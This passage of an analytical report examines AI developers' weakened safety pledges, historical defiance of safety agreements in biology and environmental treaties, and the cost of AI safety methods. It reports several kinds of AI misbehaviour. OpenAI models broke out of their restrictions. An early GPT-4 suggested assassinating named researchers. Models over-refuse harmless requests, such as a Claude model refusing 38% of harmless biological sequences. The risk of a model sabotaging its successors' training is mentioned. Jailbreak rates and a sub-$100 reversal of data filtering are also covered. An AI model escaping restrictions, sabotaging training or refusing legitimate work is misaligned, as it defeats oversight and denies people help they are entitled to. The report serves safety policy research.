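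Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promises to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3 whatever anyone else does. The change affects future models that would need much stronger protections. Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic used to start from a high standard and could lower it if its rivals were careless. Now it starts from a lower standard and raises it if its rivals are careful or if it has a clear lead.

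Anthropic now publishes a "roadmap" of safety goals in place of the old promises and grades its own progress. The goals include keeping records of all its critical development work and using AI to search those records for threats. Anthropic says the goals are not hard commitments. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to the risks that other developers create anyway, it must publish a comparison with those developers. In that case, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps to oversee the company, must also approve the risk report.

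Anthropic attributes the change to a collective-action problem, in which a careful company that paused alone would leave careless ones to set the pace. In its February announcement, it added that the old thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because stronger models were available by the time it ended. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but such unclear evidence was unlikely to persuade them.

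It also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the possibility that one company could not build some safeguards alone. RAND, an American think tank, describes the highest security level it defines, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, as "currently not possible".

### One careless rival is enough

Appendix A of the new policy contains three promises that depend on competitors:

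- If Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close to one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses if Anthropic no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument for theirs, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay its own work if necessary.
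- If a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could add at a similar cost or less, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it helps double the pace of AI progress. The first two promises therefore do not apply to weaker models, even ones that could help someone make a weapon.

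Suppose Anthropic has such a model and four rivals are close behind, but only three of them can show that their systems are safe. The first promise doesn't apply, because Anthropic has no clear lead. The second doesn't apply either, because one rival can't show that its system is safe. Anthropic would then have no duty to delay, so the most careful developer's obligations would depend on the least careful capable one.

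Even four careful rivals might not be enough, because Anthropic needs strong evidence about each one. If it has an 80% chance of getting that evidence for any one rival, and the chances are independent, its chance of getting it for all four is only 41%. Anthropic admits it often won't have enough information to know whether a promise applies.

The appendix gives rivals a reason to be careful. A company that wants Anthropic to slow down can help bring that about by making its own systems safer and proving it. But this works only if every other capable company does the same. The game with the students was similar, in that one doubtful stranger was enough to make the group stop cooperating. The promise about having a lead is easier to keep, since a company that is ahead can use its lead to work on safety without falling behind.

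### A broken promise or a bad one?

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who defended the change by telling TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had also recently suggested that no AI company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

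Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, has a broader objection to the old policy. He thinks companies know too little about future risks to choose good binding rules in advance, and may end up forcing themselves to do the wrong thing. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model was dangerous, because once it declared that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to pay for very expensive safeguards or pause. Without that penalty, a company may find it easier to be honest about the danger.

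Many of the critics don't want Anthropic to go back to the old policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks that if Anthropic wasn't going to keep its promises, it was right to say so in advance. Oliver Habryka, who wants Anthropic to stop building stronger models and campaign for a pause, calls the old policy unworkable and says Anthropic should never have published it. These critics object that people relied on it. Habryka recalls Anthropic employees saying on more than a dozen occasions that the policy tied the company to the mast, as Odysseus had himself tied to resist the Sirens. When someone complained that the policy was unclear about when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic can't have read it.

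Williams and Freund think the promise was always weaker than it sounded, because the exception for careless rivals made it conditional. That is a fair reading of the text, but the exception was in a footnote, and they agree that Anthropic failed to correct the impression that its pledge was binding. As thezvi points out, the footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards only if another developer had reached a threshold or was about to, while the new policy lets it do so even if it is the first to reach one.

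Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to the alternatives. Anthropic would have fallen behind if it had kept the pledge and honoured it, and if it had used the exception instead, it would have been tempted to argue that it was adding little risk even when it was adding a lot. They still worry that other companies will use Anthropic's example as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing more in return.

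The loss of trust may matter more than the loss of the rule itself. In the newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that convincingly commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. Anthropic would now find it harder to convince rivals of such a commitment. Supporters of the change can answer that rivals who understood Anthropic's position never believed the old pledge. Yudkowsky says he never believed it.

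### Competitive pressure or honest learning?

Companies wrote their first safety frameworks when they knew little about the systems they were trying to control. Some of the rules were bound to be bad, so weakening a rule may improve it. To tell whether a company is learning or giving in to competition, we can ask whether it would have made the same change if it had no rivals.

In October 2024 Anthropic extended the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had made its teams test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A company without rivals might well have done the same, but it would have had much less reason to drop a pledge to pause. It could write better tests if the existing ones were ambiguous, and wait if nobody could yet protect a model from foreign spies. Waiting costs any company money, but Anthropic argues that it also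 endangers the world if a less careful developer continues, a danger that exists only when there are rivals.

Weakening a safety rule just as it starts to constrain the company also invites suspicion. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the list of thieves that its new security had to stop. It excluded all employees who had access to the systems that process model weights, or who could request that access. Anthropic explained that few employees could steal a model, and that criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking a model into answering. That may be true, but the change also made the standard easier to meet just when the company had to meet it.

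The timing in 2026 is less clear. A week before the new policy came out, Dario Amodei said Anthropic was under "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Some of its models had also come close to the old thresholds. But Karnofsky has said he began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, so it was not a sudden response to a rival's latest model.

A company that revises its rules because it has learned more should make some of them stricter, and Anthropic did. In 2024 it added a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and in 2026 it added the danger that a model with access to sensitive systems might sabotage the training of its successors. It also began to report on more of the models it uses internally. But nearly all the stricter rules are about what Anthropic studies and publishes, while it loosened the rules about what it must do if the results are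 bad. Pressure from competitors would produce that pattern, because reporting delays a company far less than pausing does.

Four companies retreated from their safety commitments, but this is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it seems. They had copied parts of their frameworks from each other, so they may also have copied the same mistakes and discovered them at about the same time.

Anthropic probably made most of the changes to its tests and reports because of what it had learned. Competition better explains why it dropped its pledge, as Anthropic itself says. It wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to carelessness it expected from rivals. A race to the bottom can therefore start when a developer merely expects its rivals to be careless.

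### Outside checks and temporary pauses

Some practices became stricter in 2026 even as the pledges weakened. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to order an outside review of any risk report and to approve the reviewers. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and no close personal relationships with its staff. In a public review, they may criticise the company freely as long as they don't disclose its confidential information.

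Unless the trust asks for a review, Anthropic must get one only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out information that an outside researcher would need to judge the risk. Williams and Freund complained before the April change that Anthropic would mostly be "grading its own homework". In July the company also reduced internal access to the complete reports. It had promised them to all staff with regular clearance but now guarantees them to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

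Companies also seem to care how they compare with each other. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that companies showed little or no interest in its survey at first, but that more than half answered the latest one and it was already affecting their internal discussions. Tegmark benefits if the survey seems influential, but a company that didn't care about its safety reputation would have no reason to answer.

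OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 are stronger evidence, because the company lost research time while its rivals were free to continue. It twice stopped some of its most important work after weakening its written pledge, so a company's conduct can improve even when its promises get worse.

But those pauses came after OpenAI's models had broken out of their restrictions, and OpenAI decided for itself when to resume. Under the old if-then pledges, a company was supposed to stop before a dangerous model could do harm. Stopping afterwards is enough only if people can recover from the first serious failure.

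## What happened when people defied a safety consensus in other technologies?

People have defied safety agreements in several other fields, and so far the world has recovered each time. In four well-documented cases, a scientist, a government, a businessman or a group of factory owners did something that nearly everyone with a say had agreed nobody should do. These cases help test the idea that one careless actor can set the outcome for everyone.

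### Gene-edited babies in Shenzhen

By 2018 many laboratories could edit the DNA of a human embryo, but very few scientists thought it safe to let an edited embryo become a baby. The editing tool, CRISPR, can cut DNA in the wrong place, and the child could pass any mistake on to its own children. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit had said it would be irresponsible to create such a baby until researchers had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed to it. Chinese guidelines had ruled it out since 2003.

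He Jiankui, an associate professor in Shenzhen, defied the safety consensus on editing human embryos. Xinhua's *Three jailed in China's "gene-edited babies" trial* (2019) reports that his team forged an ethics certificate, recruited eight couples in which the man had HIV, and edited embryos to make the children immune to the virus. Two of the women gave birth to three babies.

Several American scientists knew about He Jiankui's gene-editing project and didn't alert the authorities. It became public in November 2018, when a journalist found it in a Chinese register of clinical trials just before a second gene-editing summit, in Hong Kong. He Jiankui then announced the first births and defended the work on stage. A Shenzhen court later sentenced him to three years in prison, fined him about $430,000 and convicted two colleagues.

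The court said the three had acted "in the pursuit of personal fame and gain". He Jiankui told the summit that he was proud of the work and would have tried it on his own baby first. Both accounts may be true. One sincere person who underestimates the danger is enough to cause the unilateralist's curse, and the chance to be first gives that person a reason not to look hard for it. But the forged certificate suggests He knew what a real ethics committee would have decided. Times Higher Education reported that MIT Technology Review had published parts of his manuscript as evidence that he ignored both scientific and ethical norms.

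The children bore nearly all the risk and gained little, since fertility clinics can already wash HIV out of sperm. Nobody can now remove the edits. Zhou Qi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences told Xinhua that the effect would be irreversible if edited genes entered the human gene pool. But with only three edited people among eight billion, a noticeable change to the gene pool would take many generations, if it ever happened. Since 2021, implanting an edited embryo has been a crime in China, and by 2025 no other scientist had announced the birth of a gene-edited baby.

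### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

The Biological Weapons Convention, which governments began to sign in 1972, bans developing, producing and stockpiling germs as weapons. The Soviet Union, one of the three governments that took charge of the treaty's official documents, built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff.

The convention had no inspectors, so the Soviet government could cheat with little risk. It also distrusted the Americans. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, Biopreparat, later recalled that people there believed the United States was cheating too, although President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in 1969. The most dangerous breach of the treaty therefore stemmed partly from a mistaken belief that a rival was already breaking it.

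In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Alibekov told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace an exhaust filter. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) found that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running from the site to the southern edge of the city. The zone followed the direction of the wind shortly before the outbreak, and livestock had died farther along the same line. Meselson and colleagues estimated that less than a gram of spores had escaped.

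Alibekov thought that hundreds of thousands of people could have died if the wind had blown the other way, over the rest of the city. That is hard to believe for such a small leak, but the death toll could easily have been higher. The leak could not have started an epidemic, because anthrax hardly ever passes from one person to another, but the Soviet programme also produced smallpox, which is contagious.

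Soviet officials blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. When Western newspapers reported a disaster, American intelligence analysts rechecked satellite images and signal intercepts from the spring of 1979. According to the National Security Archive, they found signs of roadblocks, decontamination trucks and a visit by the defence minister. But the meat story convinced some outside experts, including Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who changed his mind after his team interviewed victims' families and mapped the deaths in the 1990s. Boris Yeltsin, who had run the region for the Communist Party in 1979, admitted in 1992 that military work had caused the outbreak, though two Russian generals still doubted it.

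The programme continued for more than a decade after the leak, despite the deaths and the suspicion abroad. A government can evidently break a treaty on a huge scale for years, even after an accident gives outsiders good reason to suspect it.

### A hundred tons of iron

In parts of the ocean, plankton grow slowly because the water contains little iron. Adding iron makes them multiply and absorb carbon dioxide, and some of that carbon may stay in the deep sea if they die and sink. In 2008 the parties to two treaties on dumping at sea decided that nobody should add iron to the ocean except for legitimate scientific research, according to *Marine geoengineering* by the IMO, the United Nations' shipping agency.

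Russ George, an American businessman, had tried for years to make money from ocean fertilisation, and one of his companies had gone bankrupt. In July 2012 he was chief scientist on a voyage paid for by Old Massett, a Haida village on islands off western Canada. Scientific American's *Can Controversial Ocean Iron Fertilization Save Salmon?* reports that a fishing boat released about 110 metric tons of iron compounds more than 300 kilometres west of the islands. The village had borrowed $2.5 million, more than a fifth of its annual budget, hoping to revive its salmon and sell carbon credits.

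George pointed out that record salmon runs had followed three volcanic eruptions, which scatter iron-rich ash, and called that "pretty good data". Other scientists doubted that a shortage of iron was what limited plankton there. *Pacific Ocean Hacker Speaks Out* (Lockley, 2012) quotes loan papers showing that the bank funding the project found no independent support for the claim that George's company was a world leader in the field. The bank lent the money anyway because the village's own funds guaranteed the loan, which left it little reason to consider the effect on the ocean.

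The ETC Group, a campaign organization, says in *Ocean Fertilization near Haida Gwaii* that it exposed the project in October 2012, three months after the voyage. Climate Central (2012) reported that the president of the Haida nation said villagers would not have agreed to the project if anyone had told them it might cause harm or breach international rules. Critics called the release a blatant violation of two treaties. Legal Planet's *Canada's ocean fertilization flap, and its significance* (2012) disagreed, because the treaty parties had adopted only non-binding decisions. However, Canadian officials said they had warned the project's leaders in May that they would need a permit under Canadian law, SciTechDaily reported.

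*Satellite bio-optical and altimeter comparisons of phytoplankton blooms* (Xiu, Thomas and Chai, 2014) found that the iron had produced the strongest local bloom in ten years, about twice as strong as one that followed a volcanic eruption in 2008. But the bloom covered a small area for a short time, fading by September. Over the whole Gulf of Alaska, it drew down about a tenth as much carbon as the eruption had. A survey of small sea animals found record numbers of copepods, which eat plankton, but the effect on salmon and any harm to oxygen levels in the water remained uncertain.

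The treaty parties expressed "grave concern", the company removed George as a director, and Canadian officers searched its offices. In 2013 the parties to the newer treaty adopted an amendment that would make the ban binding. By 2025 only nine countries had accepted it, so it is still not in force. By then the parties were also worried about a growing number of ocean projects, some of them commercial. A lack of buyers may have been the main thing that stopped others from copying George at the time. A German businessman named in the loan papers as a possible broker told a newspaper he had turned the project down because nobody would ever be able to sell the credits.

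### Banned gas from eastern China

CFC-11 is a gas that manufacturers once used to make insulating foam. It destroys the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects people from ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty that every member of the United Nations has joined, countries agreed to end production by 2010.

Montzka, Dutton and colleagues (2018) reported in *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* that someone was probably making CFC-11 again. Monitoring stations around the world showed that its concentration in the air was falling more slowly than expected. Emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002 to 2012. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north.

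Stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China, helped to locate the unexpected CFC-11 emissions. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, attribute about 60% of the global increase to eastern China, with a margin of error of 40 percentage points. The origin of the rest is uncertain, partly because few regions have stations that can trace emissions this way.

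Meanwhile the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, talked to people in the Chinese foam industry. In *New EIA report uncovers illegal CFC-11 production and use in China*, it said that 18 companies in ten provinces had confirmed using the gas, and that traders described this as normal. UPI (2018) reported that factory owners knew this was illegal but used the gas because it was cheap. Like Volkswagen with its emissions, they saved money at the expense of people who weren't their customers, rather than misjudging the danger as George may have done.

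The Chinese environment ministry checked 1,172 companies in the second half of 2018, found CFC-11 in raw materials at ten of them and destroyed two illegal production sites, according to China Daily. A Chinese court later imposed the country's first prison sentence over the gas. By 2019, global emissions had fallen back to about their 2008 to 2012 level. But Cooling Post quoted a campaigner saying that the few small sites China had found could not have made the estimated 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes a year. If that is right, most of the illegal producers stopped without being caught, perhaps because they saw that inspectors were looking.

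Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that the extra emissions delayed the ozone layer's recovery by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide, and that each additional million tonnes delays it by about three years. At 50,000 tonnes a year, the factories would have taken twenty years to produce a million tonnes. The harm reached everyone, but it built up slowly enough for scientists to notice it, debate it and publish before it became severe.

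Lawful emissions may do more damage to the ozone layer than the factories that defied the treaty. The treaty still lets factories use ozone-depleting chemicals as raw materials for other products, and some of the chemicals leak. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) describes a projection that these leaks will delay recovery by about seven years, at least five times the delay from illegal CFC-11. Some emissions have persisted despite enforcement. *CCl4 emissions in eastern China during 2021–2022* found that the region was still emitting about 7,600 tonnes a year of carbon tetrachloride, a related chemical that countries had agreed to phase out for most uses.

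### The recombinant DNA pause

Scientists sometimes keep an agreement to hold off on risky research. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different species and grow it in bacteria, a method called recombinant DNA. In July 1974, Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten other American scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would have put DNA from animal viruses, including ones that cause cancer, into bacteria. Researchers usually used a species that lives in the human gut, so an altered strain might have infected people.

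The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could go ahead with precautions suited to the risk. Berg later wrote that everyone had observed the pause, and no clear breach is known.

The people asking for restraint were the ones best able to do this work, which helped. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method, both signed the letter. Few laboratories had the skill to do the experiments, and most depended on public grants. Their scientists also made their names by publishing, and publishing a forbidden experiment would have revealed that they had done it.

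Scientists also gave up little by observing the pause. It covered only two kinds of experiment and lasted about seven months, and a meeting was already planned to decide what came next. A rival might publish first, but a scientist who waited would not lose a fortune, because the biotechnology industry hardly existed. Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first companies to use the method, until 1976.

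By 1977, American researchers with federal grants had to follow official guidelines, and several teams were racing to copy the insulin gene, which had obvious commercial value. A team at the University of California, San Francisco used a ring of bacterial DNA that officials had not yet certified as safe. The researchers said they then destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved ring. Nobody was hurt, but with commercial rewards at stake, a respected laboratory had broken the rules only a few years after its own profession had helped to write them.

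We also can't be sure that the pause held everywhere. Soviet leaders founded Biopreparat around the same time, partly to apply the new genetics to weapons, and a secret laboratory would not have published its results. A breach may not have mattered, though, since the experiments turned out to be much safer than people had feared.

### Why no defier decided the outcome for the world

The four cases have little in common apart from the defiance:

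| | Skill and money needed | How visible it was | Where the harm went | Could anyone reverse it? | Did the defier think it safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene-edited babies | Expert team, moderate funds | Hidden until after the first births | Three children, perhaps their descendants | No | Apparently |
| Soviet weapons | A state's resources | Deaths were visible, but their cause was disputed for 13 years | One side of a city and farms downwind | Not the deaths | No, but probably trusted its safeguards |
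| Iron dumping | A fishing boat and $2.5 million | Visible from space, but public only after three months | One patch of ocean | The bloom faded by itself | Yes |
| CFC-11 | Ordinary factories | Invisible locally, measurable worldwide | Everywhere, a little from each factory | Mostly, but slowly | Probably didn't consider it |

A strong safety consensus doesn't stop everyone. Those who defied one include a university scientist with good credentials and a government that had helped to look after the treaty it broke. In the CFC-11 case, the Chinese government was a party to the treaty but either didn't know what its factories were doing or didn't stop them. These cases are evidence against the argument that AI developers will all follow a rule because every serious expert agrees on it.

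But no single defier decided what happened to the rest of the world. The consensus was only part of the reason. It meant that few scientists copied He, and it gave the Chinese authorities a reason to act against the foam factories. Biology, the weather and the small scale of what one actor could do, not the consensus, kept the anthrax spores in one part of Sverdlovsk and made George's bloom fade.

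The cheapest acts also needed the most repetition to do serious harm. George would have needed roughly a hundred times as much iron to have a hundred times the effect. A single foam factory did little damage to the ozone layer. The Soviet programme was the only one of the four that could have killed millions of people quickly, and it needed the resources of a superpower.

### Which of these limits would AI remove?

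The most obvious difference is that AI models are easy to copy. He Jiankui needed more couples, embryos and doctors for each additional gene-edited baby, while a developer that publishes a model's weights can supply a million users for little more than the cost of the downloads. One careless decision can therefore have worldwide effects without anyone repeating it.

A dangerous AI agent might also spread by itself, more like smallpox than anthrax. For that case, the 1977 influenza pandemic is a better precedent than Sverdlovsk. A strain that had disappeared twenty years earlier came back, and it was so similar to viruses from about 1950 that many virologists suspect it came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial. If they are right, one careless team caused a pandemic. The team didn't defy any consensus that we know of, but its mistake affected people around the world because the virus could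 copy itself.

There would also be less time to respond to a breach involving AI. Five years passed between the first rise in CFC-11 emissions and the first public report of it, a delay the ozone layer could withstand. AI agents can attack a network within hours. A monitoring system that took three months to catch a breach, as campaigners did with the iron, would be much too slow for an agent that was already copying itself.

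The rewards for carelessness are also far larger in AI. Russ George found no buyers for his carbon credits, and He Jiankui lost his job and his freedom. A careless AI developer may earn billions of dollars from a system before anybody learns that it is dangerous, and the next developer will notice the money as well as the danger. The AI industry therefore resembles the insulin race of 1977 more than the pause of 1974.

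Training a frontier AI model is harder to hide than what some of the defiers did. It takes a huge data centre, which is easier to see from a satellite than a small chemical works or a laboratory in a Shenzhen clinic. But a satellite can't show whether the people inside are careful. And modifying a model that another developer has published doesn't require a huge data centre, and may cost less than George spent on iron.

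A careless company that releases a weak model today may do no more lasting harm than the iron did. The four cases are reassuring about AI only as long as the strongest system a careless developer can build is also too weak to do more lasting harm than that.

### The cases that nobody can count

These examples are also only the ones that people found out about. The Soviet programme attracted worldwide suspicion because it killed people near a city, and a site with better filters might have attracted none. Scientists noticed the CFC-11 because they already had stations measuring it. The list leaves out cases that nobody detected, so defiance is probably more common than it looks.

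Counting only the people who defied a consensus makes consensus look weaker than it is, because it also leaves out those who considered defying it and gave up. In 2019 Denis Rebrikov, a Russian biologist, announced plans to implant gene-edited embryos. The Russian health ministry called this premature, and Rebrikov is not known to have gone ahead. Others presumably dropped similar plans that they had never announced.

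The absence of a worldwide disaster is also weak evidence because it could be luck. If each act of defiance had a 20% chance of causing one, four in a row would still pass without a disaster 41% of the time. With a 50% chance, they would do so about 6% of the time. And if one of them had killed everyone, nobody would be left to study it, so people can only study cases that humanity survived.

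## Would cheaper safety methods bring careless developers up to standard?

The Chinese factories that made foam with CFC-11 used it because it was cheap. If a harmless substitute had been cheaper, they would have had no reason to break the law. Some AI safety researchers hope to influence careless developers in the same way, by making safety methods so cheap that nobody gains much by skipping them.

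### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the extra money, extra time or lost performance involved in building a safe system instead of an unsafe one. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, argued that a project that wants its AI aligned must write extra code, do extra testing and give up some of the fastest ways of working. He expected it to take at least 50% longer, or two years longer, whichever was less, than a project with the same ideas and computing power that cut every corner. According to Wiktionary, the phrase "alignment tax" first appeared in a 2019 talk by AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who credited Yudkowsky with the idea.

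GreaterWrong's entry *alignment tax* describes two ways to deal with the problem. Companies and governments can become willing to accept the tax, or researchers can reduce it until developers are willing to accept what is left. Reducing the tax is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to become more conscientious.

Jan Leike, who led safety work at OpenAI, divided the tax into three parts in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is the ability a model loses by being aligned. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computing the aligned model needs to match the unaligned one, so a model that has to write two answers and keep the better one has a tax of 100%. A development tax is the work and money spent aligning the model, and a time-to-deployment tax is the delay before release. Leike thinks even a 10% performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market,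 because customers can easily switch to another company's model.

Leike's categories include two different costs. A model that refuses harmless requests loses customers, even if it is as capable as before, and aligning a model takes experts, who are scarce. Publishing a method reduces the need for experts, because other developers don't have to reinvent it. But those developers still have to pay for the computers that run the method, and they still lose customers if their model refuses harmless requests.

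### Three developers and a falling price

A developer will adopt a safety method voluntarily only when the private benefit, b, is greater than the cost, c. The benefit includes extra sales to cautious customers, a lower risk of lawsuits, and the value the company's leaders place on avoiding a catastrophe. As c falls, developers with a lower b start to adopt the method.

Suppose three developers, A, B and C, are certain to reach dangerous capability. Without a particular safety method, the chance of causing a catastrophe is 4% for A, 10% for B and 20% for C. The method halves each developer's chance. A would pay up to 30% of its running costs for it, B up to 5% and C nothing.

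| Cost of the method | Who adopts it | Total risk if failures are independent | Total risk if failures are nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Nobody | 30.9% | 20% |
| 24% | A | 29.4% | 20% |
| 1% | A and B | 25.5% | 20% |
| Below zero | A, B and C | 16.2% | 10% |

Cutting the cost from 24% to 1% is a great technical achievement, but it lowers the total risk by only four percentage points, or not at all if failures are nested. Most of the benefit comes when C adopts the method, and C won't do so while it costs anything. Even if the method costs nothing, C has no reason to adopt it unless it makes C's product better or cheaper.

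C's b might be zero because its customers don't notice the danger, no court will make it pay, and its leaders think catastrophe is far-fetched. For the same reasons, we should expect C to be careless in general. So cheaper methods will tend to spread first to the developers that need them least. Some companies may have a negative b. If a newcomer wins customers by refusing fewer requests than its rivals, a method that makes its model refuse more would hurt its sales even if the method were free.

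### What safety costs now

Some of these costs have fallen quickly. Anthropic filters weapons requests with AI systems called classifiers. The prototype in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests. An improved version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but it added 23.7% to computing costs and led the model to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues write in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) that the added computing and refusals made the system less practical to deploy.

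Anthropic's new system first checks each conversation with a simple detector, which takes very little computing because it uses internal numbers the model already produces as it writes an answer. Only suspicious conversations go to a classifier that needs more computing and examines the request and the answer together. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to computing and refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. On a billion harmless requests, that would mean 500,000 refusals, compared with 3.8 million under the earlier system. The new system is also stronger against attacks. In 1,700 hours, attackers found one serious weakness and no universal jailbreak, meaning a single trick that works on most dangerous questions in a field.

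An average of 0.05% can still leave a few customers badly affected. In *BioFirewall* (2026), researchers asked Claude models to screen biological sequences. Sonnet 5 refused 38% of the harmless ones and Opus 4.8 refused 7%, though both refused roughly four-fifths of the toxins. A biologist whose work a model keeps refusing has a strong reason to try a less careful company's model. The difference between the two Claude models suggests that many refusals of harmless sequences are avoidable.

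Developers can also remove dangerous material before training begins. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched the training text for suspicious biological terms and used a small classifier to check some of the documents that contained them. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training. It greatly reduced the models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, and tests showed no loss of other abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject. But they could still use dangerous information if somebody supplied it in the conversation.

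Even this protection is weak for models that anyone can download. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the hardest safeguard to remove so far, yet puts the cost of reversing it at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues used small models, and reversing the filtering in a larger one would cost more.

Safety training can take very little time and computing power and still greatly reduce a model's performance. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful requests. This took ten minutes on eight chips. The share of harmful answers fell from 60% to less than 1%, but the model's average score on mathematics and science tests fell from 63% to 32%. With a different set of examples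 that included longer reasoning, the score fell by only seven points, but the model still gave harmful answers 31% of the time.

Researchers have since reduced this loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes rewriting the safety examples to resemble the model's own way of reasoning, which preserved much more of its accuracy. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculated at each step of training which change would make the model safer and which would make it reason better. When the two conflicted, they removed the part of the safety change that worked against reasoning.

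In a model with seven billion weights, the average safety score rose from 44% to 93%. General ability hardly changed, falling from 65.5% to 64.8%, though the score on one coding test fell from 40% to 34%. But after the safety training, the model refused 48% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, up from 5%. Extra training on such requests reduced this to 22%. Sun and colleagues therefore removed most of the loss in reasoning, but a company using their method would still refuse many more legitimate requests from customers.

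Safeguards against loss of control may be harder to make cheap. OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run its models, which is twice the level that Leike thought might be prohibitive.

### A safety method that customers wanted

One safety method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, spread because it made the product better. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI used this method to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which followed instructions instead of just continuing the text. On average, people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size.

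Leike roughly guesses that developing InstructGPT cost 5% to 20% as much as developing GPT-3. The work took about nine months the first time, but OpenAI could later do it in three by reusing data and code. Most of OpenAI's customers preferred the resulting model, so for them the method improved performance. Even developer C would adopt a safety method that made most customers prefer its model.

But customers mainly wanted a more helpful model, and a developer can provide that without training the model to refuse dangerous requests. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) describes an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained only to be helpful. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI trained GPT-4 further to make it less harmful before releasing it. A careless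 company could skip that second round of training and still profit from the first.

Customers sometimes prefer the less restricted product. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with cautious safeguards that also blocked some legitimate uses. Stable Diffusion and Midjourney had fewer safeguards, and more people adopted them. Leike notes that the products differed in other ways too, so the safeguards may not have been the reason.

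Safety methods that improve the product can also speed up the race. Human feedback made GPT-4 more useful, and a more useful model earns money that its developer can spend on a more powerful one. Guest and colleagues therefore want governments and foundations to concentrate on research that reduces large-scale risks more than it increases usefulness, since companies will pay for useful research anyway. This is sensible advice for spending public money, but it weakens the hope that cheap methods will spread by themselves, because the research that companies neglect is likely to produce the methods that benefit them least. Even if those methods were free, somebody might have to make careless developers use them.

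### Why free methods go unused

Less careful developers already have many free safety methods available. O'Brien and colleagues released their code, and Anthropic has published the design of its classifiers. There is little evidence on whether less careful companies use such methods well, and it is mixed. DeepSeek gave its R1 model a round of training for helpfulness and harmlessness, but Huang and colleagues cite testers who broke its safeguards with automatically generated attacks every time they tried. DeepSeek's later V4 Pro was also easy to jailbreak, but Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most malicious hacking requests.

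Lack of knowledge probably explains little of this at large companies. *SAVeR²* has co-authors at Alibaba and a company in the Ant group. It applied its method to the full version of DeepSeek-R1, using 1,024 Chinese-made chips, and raised the model's score for safe reasoning from 38% to 73%. A small start-up might lack the experts or the chips to do the same, and free code and technical help would be most useful there.

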